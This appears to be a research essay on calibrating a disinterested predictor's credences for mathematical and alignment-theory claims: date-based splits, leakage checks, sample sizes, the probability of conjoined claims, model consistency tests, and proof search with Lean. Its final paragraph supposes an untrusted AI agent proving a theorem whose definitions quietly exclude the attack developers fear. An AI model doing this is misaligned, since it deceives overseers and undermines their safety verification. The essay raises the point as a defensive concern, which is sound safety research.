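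A question that assumes an unproven mathematical claim may have no defined answer. For example, a researcher might ask how likely a debate protocol is to be secure, given that factoring is hard. If a fast factoring method exists, the assumption contradicts the axioms and has a probability of exactly 0, so the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Bengio and colleagues warn that any answer to such a question would satisfy the training objective, and suggest rejecting questions whose conditions are impossible or extremely improbable. In September 2026, such a filter would probably have accepted a question that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false a month later. It is safer to ask for the probability of the single statement "if factoring is hard, the protocol is secure", which always has a truth value, although it is trivially true if factoring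 is easy.

### Training on settled claims

Textbook theorems alone would make a poor training set because nearly all of them are true, so a network could do well by answering "true" every time. Developers would also need conjectures in their original wording, including those that later proved false.

Researchers could add claims that a computer can settle by exhaustive calculation, such as whether the honest side can force a win in a randomly generated small debate. These claims would provide almost unlimited quick feedback, which the strongest calibration theorem for logical inductors requires. They would not show how well the network does on claims too large to settle this way.

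Researchers most need credences for claims that the system cannot settle itself. A stronger solver can later settle some of them. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the third model proposed answers to 17 of the 92 conjectures that two earlier models had left unresolved. If someone had recorded the first model's credences in those 17 conjectures, experts could check the proposed answers to measure that model's judgement on problems it could not solve.

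Developers should split the claims by date, for example by training the network on what people knew at the end of 2025 and testing it on claims settled in 2026. A random split could put the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis in the training data and the APSP hypothesis in the test, although the same algorithm refuted both. Even with a split by date, claims that one discovery settles should count as roughly one test. LawZero's plan to attach a source and date to every report would make splitting by date easier.

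Answers can still leak into the training data. For example, a web page dated 2019 may contain a correction from 2026. The wording of a test question can also give the answer away, such as by including an odd condition that only the eventual proof needed. One check is to compare the network's scores on claims settled shortly before and shortly after the cutoff date. If its AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.65, much of its apparent skill probably came from memorization. The test should also run without web access.

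Recalibration requires a separate set of settled claims. Developers could fit a correction to claims settled in the first half of 2026 and test it on those settled in the second half. If they have few claims, they should adjust only the average level of the probabilities, since that adjustment produced nearly all the improvement in the geometry study.

### Testing on alignment theorems

The last test should use formal alignment claims that played no part in training the system, recalibrating it or choosing between its versions. Some of these claims should contain mistakes, as Dunbar and Aaronson's printed conjecture about neural networks appears to. The system should give separate credences to the statement as printed and to the idea behind it.

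The main obstacle to checking calibration is the small number of claims. Suppose the system gives 80% to claims of which only 70% are true. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 137 independent claims. The average outcome of 30 claims with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 would be only as informative as that of about eight independent claims. Researchers could write more claims by changing one assumption at a time in known theorems, and AI provers could settle many of these variants. But the variants would be closely related, and probably easier than the claims that matter.

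### Does calibration carry over from ordinary mathematics?

There is a good case that the predictor's skill at judging mathematical claims carries over to alignment, because the theorems about debate are ordinary complexity theory. For example, the claim that a judge must read a certain number of bits concerns circuits and games, and its proof would not depend on whether the players are AI systems. A predictor that has learned to notice missing conditions or conflicts with known results could do the same here. Developers could also train it on thousands of claims about interactive proofs and circuits, the topics closest to debate, now that AI settles such claims quickly.

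The first argument against this is that the concepts are new. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their definition of stability after finding an error, and few earlier theorems use anything like it. The open claims are also unrepresentative. Researchers soon settle the easy ones, so those that remain are harder than average, and many are claims their authors hope are true.

The way researchers use the predictor could also spoil its calibration. Suppose it gives a probability above 90% to 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones. In a test set where half the claims are true, 97% of the claims it rates above 90% are true. A researcher then asks it about 1,000 variants of an oversight scheme, of which only ten work. It rates about six of the ten above 90%, along with about 20 of the other 990, so only about 23% of the variants with that rating work. The researcher could tell the system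 how many variants there were and how they were chosen, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner would adjust correctly. Researchers would have to test whether a trained network does the same.

The predictor's probabilities seem less likely to carry over to alignment claims than its ranking of which claims are most plausible. The probabilities depend on what share of claims are true, and only a track record on alignment claims can supply that figure. The ranking may stay the same even if that share changes. Without a track record on alignment claims, such a predictor would be better suited to choosing which claims to work on than to certifying that a system is safe.

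### Five claims at 90%

A safety argument usually needs several claims to be true. If it needs five, and the predictor assigns each one a probability of 90%, the probability that all five are true depends on how they are related.

If five claims each have a 90% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true depends on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they all depend on one hardness hypothesis, so that they are true or false together, it is 90%. It is lowest, at 50%, if no two of them can be false together, because each claim is then false in a different 10% of the possibilities.

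Bengio and colleagues would calculate the probability that every statement in a chain is true by multiplying together the probabilities of each one given that the earlier ones are true. These conditional probabilities show how the statements are related.

| How the claims are related | Probability of each claim, given the earlier ones | All five true | All five true, once someone proves the first |
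|---|---|---|---|
| All true or all false | 90%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Independent | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 59% | 66% |
| No two false together | 90%, 89%, 88%, 86%, 83% | 50% | 56% |

A researcher who asks only for the five separate credences cannot tell these cases apart, and should assume no more than 50%. The relation between the claims matters less at higher credences. For the whole argument to reach 90%, each claim needs a credence of 98% in the worst case and 97.9% if the claims are independent. Overconfidence matters more than this relation does. If only 80% of the claims the predictor rates at 90% are true, the probability that five independent claims are all true falls from 59% to 33%, and the worst-case probability falls to 0%.

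The researcher can also ask directly for the probability that all five claims are true and compare it with the product. Potash ran a similar test on seven current models in *Latent Coherence* (2026), with the Scientist AI proposal in mind. The models received short sets of records, such as reports from sources of varying reliability, and estimated the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of each possible hidden state, such as a source being careful, and the probability of the claim given each state. The direct estimate should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each state.

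The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed by less than two percentage points on average. Some of the others did much worse on claims that were true only if all of their parts were true, when the records described the evidence in words. In those cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by an average of 0.80 in log-odds. An upward error of that size would raise the 59% for the five independent claims to 76%.

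Potash also found that larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors in every model. Researchers can therefore use inconsistency as a warning without knowing the correct answers, but they can't use it to tell which answer to believe. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was very inconsistent, its indirect answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, whereas Haiku's direct answers had the smaller average error. Thinking for longer did not make the models more consistent.

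### Asking for a proof instead

For many claims, a researcher can now ask an AI system for a proof or a counterexample at about a dollar per attempt. If Lean accepts the proof, the system's calibration and honesty no longer matter, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. A counterexample often shows which condition the claim is missing, which a low credence can't do.

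Suppose the five claims are independent, and a search settles 60% of claims, whether they are true or false. This is close to the share of new conjectures for which the models in Jenne and colleagues' study proposed an answer. The search then has a 27% chance of refuting at least one of the five, in which case the argument fails as written. If it proves three and leaves two unresolved, the probability that all five are true rises from 59% to 81%. A perfectly calibrated predictor would have left it at 59%. Researchers should therefore try a search first and use credences for any claims it leaves unresolved.

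The claims that remain unproven may include the most important ones. Nobody knows how to prove that factoring is hard, and ARC's no-coincidence conjecture may have neither a proof nor a refutation. A decision that depends on such a claim has to rely on an estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

A disinterested predictor would be most valuable for questions that a proof checker can't settle. An untrusted agent can safely supply proofs, because Lean rejects invalid ones. But the agent could also prove a theorem whose definitions subtly exclude the attack that the developers fear, and Lean would accept the proof. A researcher would then want an honest estimate of the probability that the theorem means what it seems to mean.
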